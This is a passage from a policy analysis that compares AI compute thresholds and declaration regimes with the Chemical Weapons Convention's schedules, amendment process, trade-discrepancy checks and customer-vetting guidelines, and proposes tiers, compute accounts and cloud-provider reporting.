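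| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning | Transparency reports and incident reports; large companies must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft US bill | 10²⁵ FLOP | The model counts as a frontier model | Draft, leaked in October 2026 |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | 10²² FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run in advance | Proposal from November 2025 |
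| Draft superintelligence treaty | 10²³ FLOP of further training on an older model | Ban | Same |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | Same |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Registration and monitoring | Same |

The EU's compute threshold is more flexible than a CWC threshold because it only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model's capabilities pose no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, according to the Commission's guidelines as reproduced by PPC Land (2025). The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, but the Commission could not impose fines until a year later. It can now evaluate models,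 restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The main doubt is whether 10²⁵ is still the right threshold, since Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would soon exceed it.

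New York and Illinois have followed California with their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incidents, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. The U.S. federal debate is partly about a factor of ten in where to set the line. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported the investor David Sacks's objection that a 10²⁵ line in Anthropic's draft would eventually reach most of Silicon Valley. Critics on the other side thought the bill too lenient. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. A low line with light duties can therefore draw objections from both sides, and an international agreement would have to negotiate the line and the duties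 together.

The draft treaty uses the same unit but would ban training runs above 10²⁴, a tenth of the level at which Europe imposes extra duties. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that it used only methods from an approved list. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars. No part of the CWC's routine industry regime is as strict, and only Schedule 1 comes close.

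### An illustration with four tiers

The tiers below illustrate one way to sort AI activities. No government has proposed them, and negotiators would have to settle the numbers.

| Tier | CWC parallel | What belongs in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Schedule 1 | Models that could give serious help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks, in versions without safeguards | Use only at approved sites, for safety testing and defense |
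| 2 | Schedule 2 | The same models with safeguards; any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP | Declaration before the run, a full compute account, outside tests before release |
| 3 | Schedule 3 | Training runs from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP; runs above 10²³ mainly on biological sequences | Declaration before the run, as a range; spot checks |
| 4 | OCPF | Any site able to do more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, about 1,000 H100s | Registration; occasional checks for undeclared runs |

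Separating the first two tiers by safeguards would keep the best commercial models out of a tier meant for things with almost no civilian use. Few customers have a legitimate need for a model that will help make a nerve agent, but safety researchers do, just as the CWC lets defense laboratories keep small amounts of nerve agents. The separation is fragile, though, because a thief with the weights of a Tier 2 model could remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, whereas turning thiodiglycol into mustard agent takes a chemical plant. Companies would therefore have to guard the weights of Tier 2 models almost as closely as those of Tier 1.

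The lower limit for biology comes from Executive Order 14110, which required reports on biology models starting at 10²³ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. The order lowered the threshold because of the data a model is trained on, much as the CWC sets a lower threshold for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

The Tier 4 line follows from the Tier 3 line. To do 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% of capacity, a developer needs about 3,200 chips as fast as the H100. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take more than nine months, so setting the line at 1,000 leaves some margin for more efficient use of the chips or for a run split between two or three sites. A line that low also means registering many data centers too small to be found reliably by the satellites Koopmanschap and Barten discuss, so the authorities would depend on sales records to find them.

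### A site with 100,000 chips

Suppose a developer has a site with 100,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and a training run uses 40% of that capacity. The run does 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

| Total so far | Time since the run began | What the run has reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² FLOP | 4 minutes | The draft treaty's line for advance approval |
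| 10²³ FLOP | 42 minutes | The draft's limit on further training of older models |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | The draft's ban |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.9 days | The EU's line and Tier 3 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | California's line and Tier 2 |

The site would have entered Tier 4 once it had about a thousand chips, but no one could tell whether the model belonged in Tier 1 until evaluators had tested it.

At this speed, a notice period that starts when a run crosses a threshold is nearly useless. Providers must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ or reasonably foreseeing that they will, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*. If the developer waited until it crossed the threshold and then took the full two weeks, the notice would arrive on day 17, when the run had reached almost 6 × 10²⁵. A run that stopped at 2 × 10²⁵ would have ended 11 days earlier.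 The rule is workable because it also applies when a provider can foresee reaching the threshold, and a developer with a training plan can foresee the total before the run starts.

The CWC's timetable would also work poorly for AI. In the five days between the announcement of a Schedule 3 inspection and the inspectors' arrival, this site could do 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to start and finish a Tier 3 run. Governments would update the draft treaty's chip register every 90 days, in which time the site could complete three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. It could complete twelve between yearly declarations.

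Developers would therefore have to declare each large run before it starts, in the tier they expect it to reach. If they had to give 30 days' notice, the authorities would have about 33 days before this run passed 10²⁵ FLOP and 59 days before it passed 10²⁶. Plans change, so the agreement would also need something like the CWC's rule that a country must declare extra production five days ahead. A developer that had declared a Tier 3 run and wanted to go past 10²⁶ would have to say so by about day 24 of the run, at 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

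All of these dates assume that the chips run at 40% of capacity. At 30%, the run would take 39 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, and at 50% it would take 23. If the chips did twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers and the agreement counted each one in full, the run would take about two weeks instead of 29 days. A developer's forecast would have to include the number format and expected utilization as well as the total number of operations.

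The same site might belong to a cloud provider with 20 customers who share the building's chips equally. Each customer would need 58 days to reach 10²⁵ and more than a year and a half to reach 10²⁶, so the site could be busy all year with nothing above Tier 4 except a few modest Tier 3 runs. But if the 20 customers were fronts for one developer, their combined run would pass 10²⁵ in three days, and the provider's total chip-hours would be the same in both cases.

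## Keeping the tiers up to date

The numbers negotiators choose for AI tiers will go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. The CWC's drafters knew their lists would go out of date too, so they made the Schedules easier to change than the rest of the treaty. But the first change to the Schedules took effect only in June 2020, 23 years after the treaty did.

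### How members change the Schedules

The main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention is nearly impossible to amend. Under Article XV, a third of the members must call for a special conference. More than half of all members, or at least 97 of the 193, must then vote for the amendment, with none voting against, and every member that voted for it must ratify it.

The annexes have a shorter route for changes that are only administrative or technical. Every change to the Annex on Chemicals, which contains the Schedules, goes this way:

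1. A State Party sends its proposal to the Director-General, who passes it on to all the others.
2. The Director-General has 60 days to work out what the change would mean for the rest of the treaty.
3. The Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend for or against it.
4. Members then have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the Council's recommendation stands.
5. If anybody objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session, by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus.
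6. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the Conference sets a different period.

Members that stay silent during the 90 days count as agreeing, so an uncontroversial proposal never comes to a vote. A member that objects can delay a change by months but can't veto it. Even an unopposed proposal takes 360 days if everyone uses the full time allowed.

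The tonnages that trigger declarations and inspections are in a different annex, on verification. A change to them can take the shorter route only if it is administrative or technical, and a country that disliked a lower threshold could argue that the change was neither. The Conference would then have to settle that question as well. Article XV excludes the rules on challenge inspections and some of the confidentiality rules from the shorter route, presumably because governments felt most exposed in those areas.

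### The Novichok amendment

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, in a program that Russia never declared. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who worked in the program, told the Russian press about it in 1992, before the CWC opened for signature. He published the agents' chemical structures in a 2008 memoir. For another decade no government proposed adding the agents to a Schedule, partly, it seems, because others could have learned from a public listing what to make.

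On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury on 30 June killed a woman. The OPCW confirmed which chemical was used and that it was not on any of the Schedules. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1, and Russia followed with its own proposal. Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention* (2023) reproduces the decisions on both proposals and gives the dates of most of the steps.

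| Step | Time allowed | US, Canadian and Dutch proposal | Russian proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | No limit | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council | 90 days | Recommended adoption on 14 January 2019 | Examined it on 25 February 2019 |
| Objections | 90 days | One State Party | One State Party |
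| Conference | Next session | Adopted on 27 November 2019 | Adopted in modified form on 27 November 2019 |
| Entry into force | 180 days after notice | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The decisions don't name the objectors. The objections gave the four governments time to negotiate, and in September 2019 Russia submitted a modified version that took account of the Director-General's evaluation. It listed a narrower group of Novichoks, two individual Novichoks, and two families of carbamates, which are a different kind of nerve agent. The Conference adopted both proposals on the same day. China Daily quoted the Director-General, Fernando Arias, as calling this the first such update in the treaty's history.

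About 27 months passed between the attack and entry into force. It took more than seven months for anyone to make a proposal. The Director-General and the Council then needed three months to deal with the joint proposal. The objection and the wait for the next Conference added ten months, and the last six were mostly the fixed notice period. The process took this long even though a recent killing had made it urgent and Russia and the United States both, in the end, wanted an amendment.

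### Twelve years for a percentage

Without that pressure, the Conference took far longer to settle a much smaller question. The CWC exempts mixtures with only a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical from declaration, but leaves the Conference to decide what "low" means. For Schedule 3 chemicals and Schedule 2 precursors, the Conference settled on 30% in 2000. It did not agree on a limit for the toxic chemicals in part A of Schedule 2 until December 2009, more than 12 years after the treaty entered into force.

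In the meantime, countries set their own limits. Suppose a fluoropolymer plant produced 200 tonnes a year of a waste stream containing 2% PFIB, a toxic by-product on Schedule 2. The waste would contain four tonnes of PFIB, 40 times the declaration threshold. The plant would have declared nothing in a country that exempted mixtures up to 30%, but in a country with a 1% limit it would have had to declare, and inspectors could have visited. The 2009 decision exempts mixtures up to 1%, and those between 1% and 10% only if the yearly amount of the chemical is below the verification threshold. Four tonnes is above that threshold, so this plant now has to declare.

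OPCW members still have similar disagreements. The Director of Verification, Carolyn Browne, told the OPCW's working group on AI that they disagree about whether to declare chemicals made by biological processes and some highly potent drug ingredients (*Summary of the First Meeting*, 2025). An AI agreement would raise many questions like these, such as how much of one model's output can be used to train another before the second model belongs in the first one's tier. Inspectors might wait years for an agreed answer while each country applied its own.

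### Why chemicals could wait

Slow updates to the Schedules did limited damage to the CWC because its ban never depended on them. *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) points out that Novichoks were already chemical weapons under the general purpose criterion.

Declarations and routine inspections did depend on the Schedules, however. Before June 2020, a government that made a few kilograms of a Novichok to test gas masks did not have to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical. A company would have had to declare production only as an OCPF, and only above the 30-tonne threshold for chemicals with phosphorus or fluorine, which is far more than an assassination requires. OPCW inspectors also develop their analytical methods around the listed chemicals, as Bertha notes, so they were less likely to find an unlisted one.

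The gap was tolerable partly because chemical weapons change slowly. The agent that poisoned the Skripals came from a decades-old family and still took skill and equipment to make. Browne worries that this is changing. She told the working group that AI and synthetic biology could allow production in amounts too small to declare, and questioned whether a system based on Schedules can remain effective. The Secretariat has begun to explore a more risk-based approach, but members have not agreed on a definition of risk.

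### The same 27 months in AI

A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR introduced in 2025. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has an AI model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

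The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work by itself, since models usually finish much faster. A model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

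*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about 180-fold in the 27 months from Salisbury to the amendment, and tenfold even in the 360 days that an unopposed CWC amendment takes.

The estimated doubling time is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But even differences that small compound. A doubling time 10% longer would make the factor about 110, and one 10% shorter would make it about 320. The long-run trend that METR first reported, a doubling every six to seven months, would make it only 15 to 23.

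A time horizon 180 times as long doesn't make a model 180 times as capable, let alone as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. One of the measure's developers warned in a note for METR (2026) that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work AI can automate, and that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

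Progress is also weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with figures on real work inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

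A compute threshold should be adjusted for how quickly training gets more efficient, rather than for growth in the time horizon. Some of that growth comes from bigger training runs, which would cross a fixed threshold anyway. If developers need a third as much compute each year to reach the same ability, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 8 × 10²⁴ after 27 months to keep catching equally capable models. That is a factor of 12 rather than 180, but still enough to move a model down a whole tier.

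### Letting experts move the line

The most direct remedy is to let a technical body change thresholds without waiting for a conference. States have accepted something close to this under the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer, which lets a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on listed substances for every member, normally with effect after six months. But unlike chemical companies, which had substitutes for most of those substances, AI developers have no substitute for compute.

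The EU has already delegated the power to move an AI threshold. The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time.

So far, the Commission does not appear to have used this power. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, which dated from 2023, but that the Commission had not committed to one. In September, the EU AI Act still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

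A fast legal procedure is therefore not enough. Raising the threshold frees some capable models from scrutiny, while lowering it brings in companies that had planned on being exempt. An international body would find this harder to manage than the Commission does. A country might ratify a treaty that covered none of its companies, and foreign experts might then lower the threshold enough to cover its national champion. The United States and China would probably insist on limits, such as allowing the experts to move a threshold by no more than a factor of three a year.

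### Formulas and expiry dates

A formula would avoid handing anyone that discretion. The treaty could lower each threshold by a fixed percentage every year, or set it at a tenth of the largest declared training run. But a formula can be wrong for years before anyone can change it. Negotiators who wrote a seven-month doubling time into a treaty in early 2025 would have planned for 15-fold growth in time horizons over 27 months, while the current rate would produce 180-fold growth. A threshold tied to the largest run would rise as companies build bigger data centers, so a model could leave its tier without becoming any safer.

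Tying the rule to measured capability would be better in principle, but the measurements are too rough. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate of progress, a rule tied to a particular horizon could therefore take effect more than four months too early or too late. States would also have to accept obligations without knowing how large they would become. A country whose AI industry was just starting might see a falling threshold as a way for the leading countries to stop it from catching up.

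Expiry dates force a review without requiring anyone to predict its result. A threshold might lapse after two years unless members renewed it. The effect depends on what happens if they don't. If the rule disappears, a government that wants no rule only has to block the renewal, and can demand concessions every two years for not doing so. If a stricter rule replaces it, governments that want the stricter rule have the same leverage, and countries with large AI companies would be reluctant to sign. Companies would dislike both versions because they plan data centers more than two years ahead.

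### A catch-all for AI

The CWC deals with outdated lists through its general purpose criterion, which bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. An AI version might ban anyone from training or supplying a model to help make mass-casualty weapons, however little compute the model used. Developers could not escape this ban by using a new training method, and diplomats would not have to keep updating it.

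It would be harder to apply than the original, though, because no amount of compute is unique to weapons programs. The decision would rest on the developer's intentions or on test results, and both are open to argument. Governments might fear that rivals would use such a vague rule to demand access to any successful product. A ban alone would also repeat the Novichok problem, because inspectors would have no reason to visit a developer that had no duty to declare its model.

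The Commission's power to designate models below the EU's compute threshold comes closer to solving that problem. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a panel of scientists issues what the EU AI Act calls a "qualified alert". But somebody still has to notice the model, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

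An international agreement should probably separate what companies must declare from what they may not do. Under the CWC, adding a chemical to Schedule 1 brings declarations, inspections and the one-tonne national limit all at once, which gives governments a strong reason to contest it. An AI agreement could instead let experts add a type of model to the declaration list within 30 days, and have the listing expire after a year unless members confirmed it. Bans would still need a slower political vote, so a government that distrusted the experts would risk a year of extra paperwork for its companies and some exposure of their plans, but not a ban on their products.

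## What companies would have to declare

The paperwork required for a listing depends on its tier. Under the CWC, a laboratory that makes nerve agents for research reports exact amounts and names the recipients, while the owner of a large resin factory reports little more than an address and approximate output.

### The chemical industry's forms

| Category | Report on the past year | Forecast for the coming year | Precision |
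| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Amounts made, used, stored and shipped, with the recipients | Due 90 days before the year starts | Exact |
| Schedule 2 | Amounts made, processed, used, imported and exported, with the purposes | Due 60 days before | Exact |
| Schedule 3 | Amount made, with the purposes | Due 60 days before | Range |
| OCPF | Approximate number of plants and their output | None | Range |

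Governments must submit their reports on each year within 90 days of its end. Companies declare how much of a Schedule 3 chemical they made as one of five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or above 100,000. The ranges hide a company's sales from its competitors, but they can also hide cheating. The British factory that makes 500 tonnes of triethanolamine could make 900 and divert the extra 400, and its declaration of 200 to 1,000 tonnes would still be true.

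Every government also adds up its country's imports and exports of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical and reports the totals for each trading partner. Much of this information comes from firms with no plant to declare. Under the US rules proposed in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), a firm that only buys and sells a chemical files a report, but the government adds the figures to the national total and doesn't forward them individually.

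The totals account for most of the paperwork in Britain. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the UK's National Authority deals with about 350 organizations a year. In 2025, one declared Schedule 1 activity for the previous year, nine declared Schedule 2 activity and 66 declared other organic chemicals. The UK has no minimum for reports that only go into the totals, and 253 organizations reported these smaller amounts. No one declared Schedule 3 production, so the triethanolamine factory would have been the only such site in the country. In 1997 there were 11 such sites, and 132 organizations declared other organic chemicals, twice as many as in 2025.

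### Late declarations

The UK submitted its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, 13 days before the deadline. Seventy-six countries met that deadline, and another 25 declared over the following year, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Belgium was one day late, Singapore four and Kuwait 364. Only 72 countries met the next deadline, in March 2026. Countries are more punctual with forecasts for Schedule 2 and 3 plants. Two of 41 were late for 2026, probably because countries with such plants tend to have better-staffed authorities.

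The other 92 members sent nothing for 2024. Most of them may have had nothing to declare, but a member whose official forgot to file would also have sent nothing. Other countries' figures reveal some of the gaps. The OPCW (2025), in its report on its work in 2024, counted 124 members that had traded Schedule 3 chemicals the year before, but only 102 had sent in any declaration. At least 22 countries therefore traded these chemicals without declaring anything, though perhaps in amounts below the threshold.

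Manley (2002) recalled in *Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that few countries met their first declaration deadline, 30 days after joining, and that almost all of those that did had to send corrections later. Countries also interpreted some requirements differently, and years of discussion had not resolved the differences. The OPCW had no approved secure computer system until late 2000, so its staff handled every declaration on paper for more than three years. An AI agreement could avoid this last problem by having a secure database ready before the first declarations arrive.

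### Why importers and exporters disagree

The Secretariat checks the trade totals by comparing one country's declared exports with the other's declared imports. If the figures differ by more than the declaration threshold, it records a "transfer discrepancy" and writes to the governments. For 2023, the OPCW recorded discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers above the threshold, or 70%. The rate was 71% for 2019, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), and earlier years were similar.

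The discrepancies mostly have mundane causes. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists typing errors, liters entered as kilograms, and misread commas, since "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries. If a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter and importer declare it in different years, which creates a discrepancy in both years. Some governments count the whole weight of a mixture, while others count only the listed chemical in it. In one of the guide's examples, an exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture under a single code number, and the importer declares its two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. This produces three discrepancies, even though the totals match.

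Reporting thresholds also cause mismatches between countries' totals. If a country asks each company to report only exports above one tonne, several small exporters can report nothing while the importing country counts everything they sent. In another of the guide's examples, the exporting country's total is 1.2 tonnes and the importing country's is 2.6. Goods that pass through a third country or a free port may be counted in the wrong country's total or not counted at all.

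Governments reply on a form that lists possible causes, and one option is that they checked and found no error. So the OPCW may never learn which country's figure was right. With seven in ten large transfers flagged, a real diversion would be hard to tell from a clerical error. Smaller diversions wouldn't show up at all, because two countries' figures for a Schedule 3 chemical can differ by 29 tonnes without triggering a letter.

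Reporting works much better for Schedule 1 transfers. Governments give notice of each shipment in advance instead of adding up a year's trade, and for 2023 the sending and receiving countries had both notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers. These shipments are few and unusually closely watched, but the result suggests that an AI agreement should match both sides' records of individual transactions where possible and rely less on annual totals.

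Plant declarations also contain errors. After 108 of its 200 industry inspections in 2024, the OPCW recommended that the declaration include further information. Mistakes in declarations also led three teams to plants that were not subject to inspection.

### What AI companies report today

In 2024, the United States proposed rules that would have produced something like CWC declarations. In January, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report within 15 days when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports from American companies on any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau expected the rule to affect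 no more than 15 companies. Both proposals drew on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked, and the government does not appear to have finalized either one.

The EU collects more information. Besides the notice due at 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to record the compute, time and energy used to train them, and to give these records to the Commission's AI Office on request. A 2024 regulation on energy efficiency requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for several hundred H100s, to report their location, owner, operator and electricity use every year. This threshold is lower than the 1,000 chips suggested for Tier 4. But neither law requires anyone to report which data center a model was trained in.

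California's SB 53, like the New York and Illinois laws, is mainly about safety practices. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They don't have to disclose how much compute they used to train a model or where they trained it.

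None of these laws gives an authority two independent accounts of the same training run, which an inspectorate would need for even a rough cross-check like the OPCW's.

### Who knows what

The 1999 US rules make the operator of a chemical plant responsible for its declaration, which is sensible because the operator knows nearly everything on the form. A data center may involve three companies that each know only part of what a declaration would cover. A landlord runs the building and buys the electricity, a cloud provider owns the chips, and a developer rents them.

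Each company should declare what it knows firsthand. The data-center operator would report the location, ownership and power supply. The cloud provider would report the chips, the network and its major customers. Only the developer knows the size of the model and the amount of training data, so only it can declare a training run and forecast its total. A company that does all three jobs, as some of the largest do, would fill in the whole form, and the inspectorate would lose the benefit of separate accounts.

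A developer that rents chips from several providers should file one declaration for the whole run and list every site, so that a split run still counts as a single run. The inspectorate could issue a run number when it receives the declaration, and each provider would report the chip-hours it supplied under that number.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s at 40% of capacity takes about 69 million chip-hours. If a developer got 35 million from one provider, 20 million from another and 14 million from a third, but declared only the first two, the third provider's report would reveal the omission. A provider in a country outside the agreement would not file a report, so the omission could go unnoticed. Even if the declaration matched the providers' reports, the FLOP total would be somewhat uncertain, because the same chip-hours yield 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 50% of capacity.

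Providers should also list their major customers, because a developer that wanted to hide a run would not ask for a number. The threshold for a major customer might reasonably be 700,000 chip-hours in three months, or about 320 chips in constant use. At 40% of capacity, those chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, a tenth of the smallest Tier 3 run.

The CWC's trade figures suggest some details for the forms. Providers should count chips individually, by serial number, so that one company doesn't report 12,500 servers where another reports the 100,000 chips inside them. A run that continues from December into January should be a single entry with its own number, rather than split between two years.

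The agreement would also need a one-time inventory of models that developers had already trained. The CWC set a precedent by requiring plants to declare if they had made Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals for weapons at any time since 1946. The United States collected its initial declarations once, and BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006) then removed the requirement as outdated.

### A sample declaration

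The site with 100,000 chips might declare the following for 2027. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that a landlord, a cloud provider and a developer share the site.

| Item | Sample entry | Who knows it | Outside record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | Address and plan of four buildings | Data-center operator | Land register, satellite images |
| Ownership | Names of the owner, operator and cloud provider | Data-center operator | Company register, leases |
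| Chips | 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers, with serial numbers | Cloud provider | Chip sales, customs entries |
| Power | 120-megawatt connection; 816 gigawatt-hours used | Data-center operator | Power company's meter |
| Network | 400 gigabits a second per chip; four outside links of 100 gigabits | Cloud provider | Equipment sales, telecom contracts |
| Completed runs | One of 10²⁶ FLOP, one of 3 × 10²⁵ | Developer | Providers' bills |
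| Planned run | 10²⁶ FLOP from 1 March 2028, declared by 31 January | Developer | Chip reservations |
| Major customers | One developer, four other companies | Cloud provider | Invoices, tax records |

With 100,000 chips, the site has 876 million chip-hours in a year. Its compute account has to explain all of them.

| Use | Chip-hours |
| --- | --- |
| Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million |
| Run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 21 million |
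| Smaller training runs and experiments | 210 million |
| Running finished models for users | 490 million |
| Idle or under repair | 86 million |

The two large runs take up only a tenth of the year. At 40% of capacity, the 210 million chip-hours for smaller runs come to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for three undeclared Tier 2 runs, and even the idle time could cover one. A five-line compute account is therefore far too coarse, and the company would need to keep a job-by-job breakdown that inspectors could ask to see.

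Outside records would expose some false declarations better than others. If the provider had 100,000 chips but declared 80,000, its electricity bill would be about a quarter higher than 80,000 chips could explain. The operator might blame inefficient cooling for some of the difference, so the manufacturer's sales records would be stronger evidence. However, those records list only the first buyer, and a server can be resold several times. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a worldwide register and a chain of custody to track chips from the factory to whoever uses them. Customs records would help with chips that cross a border, but they would probably contain the same mix-ups over units, dates and transit countries as records of chemical shipments.

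Reporting a secret run's chip-hours as idle would also leave a trace in electricity use. If a working chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, and an idle one draws 0.3, a secret run of 69 million chip-hours would add about 48 gigawatt-hours, or 6%, to the year's total. The power company's meter is easily accurate enough to record that increase. It is harder to know what the total should have been, since a hot summer or more demand from users could account for a few percent.

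If the developer instead recorded secret training as work for users, the site would have the same chips, a similar electricity bill and the same invoices. Inspectors probably couldn't detect this from records kept outside the site, so they would have to look at power patterns, network traffic or job logs.

*Toward a Global Regime* aptly compares checks on compute to tax audits. Tax offices catch false returns largely because employers and banks send in their own figures. But when a company uses its own chips in its own data center, nobody else has figures on what it does there, just as no employer reports a shopkeeper's cash sales.

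### Know your customer

Declarations contain little information about who ends up with a chemical after it leaves a plant. A distributor can resell it in small amounts that no country has to declare plant by plant, and online sales have made this easier. The OPCW has published voluntary advice for sellers, the "Indicative Guidelines on Know Your Customer (KYC) in the Chemical Supply Chain". Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026) reported on 2 December that the guidelines offer practical tools for spotting suspicious transactions before a company supplies a chemical. They cover chemicals that buyers could turn into illicit drugs or explosives as well as those useful for chemical weapons.

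Even voluntary guidelines took more than a year to develop. The OPCW's *Strengthening chemical security* (2025) describes a February 2025 workshop in Nairobi that contributed to them. Later that year, the OPCW (2025) asked members to nominate reviewers with experience in chemical sales, supply chains or regulation, and planned to discuss the reviewers' suggestions on 15 December. The guidelines were launched almost a year after that.

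Chip sellers, like chemical sellers, can check who the buyer is and whether the order makes sense for that buyer's business, but they have little control over what happens to the goods after delivery. *Toward a Global Regime* therefore proposes adding checks on where chips are after the sale.

A cloud provider has more power over its customers than a chemical distributor does, because the chips never leave its building. It can see how many chips a customer is using and cut off access halfway through a run. It is also unlikely to overlook a customer large enough to matter, because a Tier 3 run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A newly registered company with no products that wanted to spend that much should raise questions. But the provider may know less than the distributor about how customers use what it sells. Rented chips could be doing almost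 anything, while thiodiglycol has few plausible uses, and many business customers expect the provider not to look at what they run.

Cloud providers could limit customer checks to businesses, collecting basic details from all of them and examining owners, source of funds and intended use only for those above the 700,000 chip-hour line. A developer that kept every account below the line would need more than ten accounts to complete a 10²⁵ run in three months, and more than a hundred for 10²⁶. A single provider might notice ten new customers with the same owner or bank account, but if each account were with a different provider, none of them would see anything odd. Because competitors are reluctant to share customer lists, providers would have to send the ownership details of medium-sized customers, perhaps those above 70,000 chip-hours, to a public authority that could look for matches. Resellers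 would have to do the same, since a provider that rents out chips in bulk may never learn who uses them.

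## The role of national authorities

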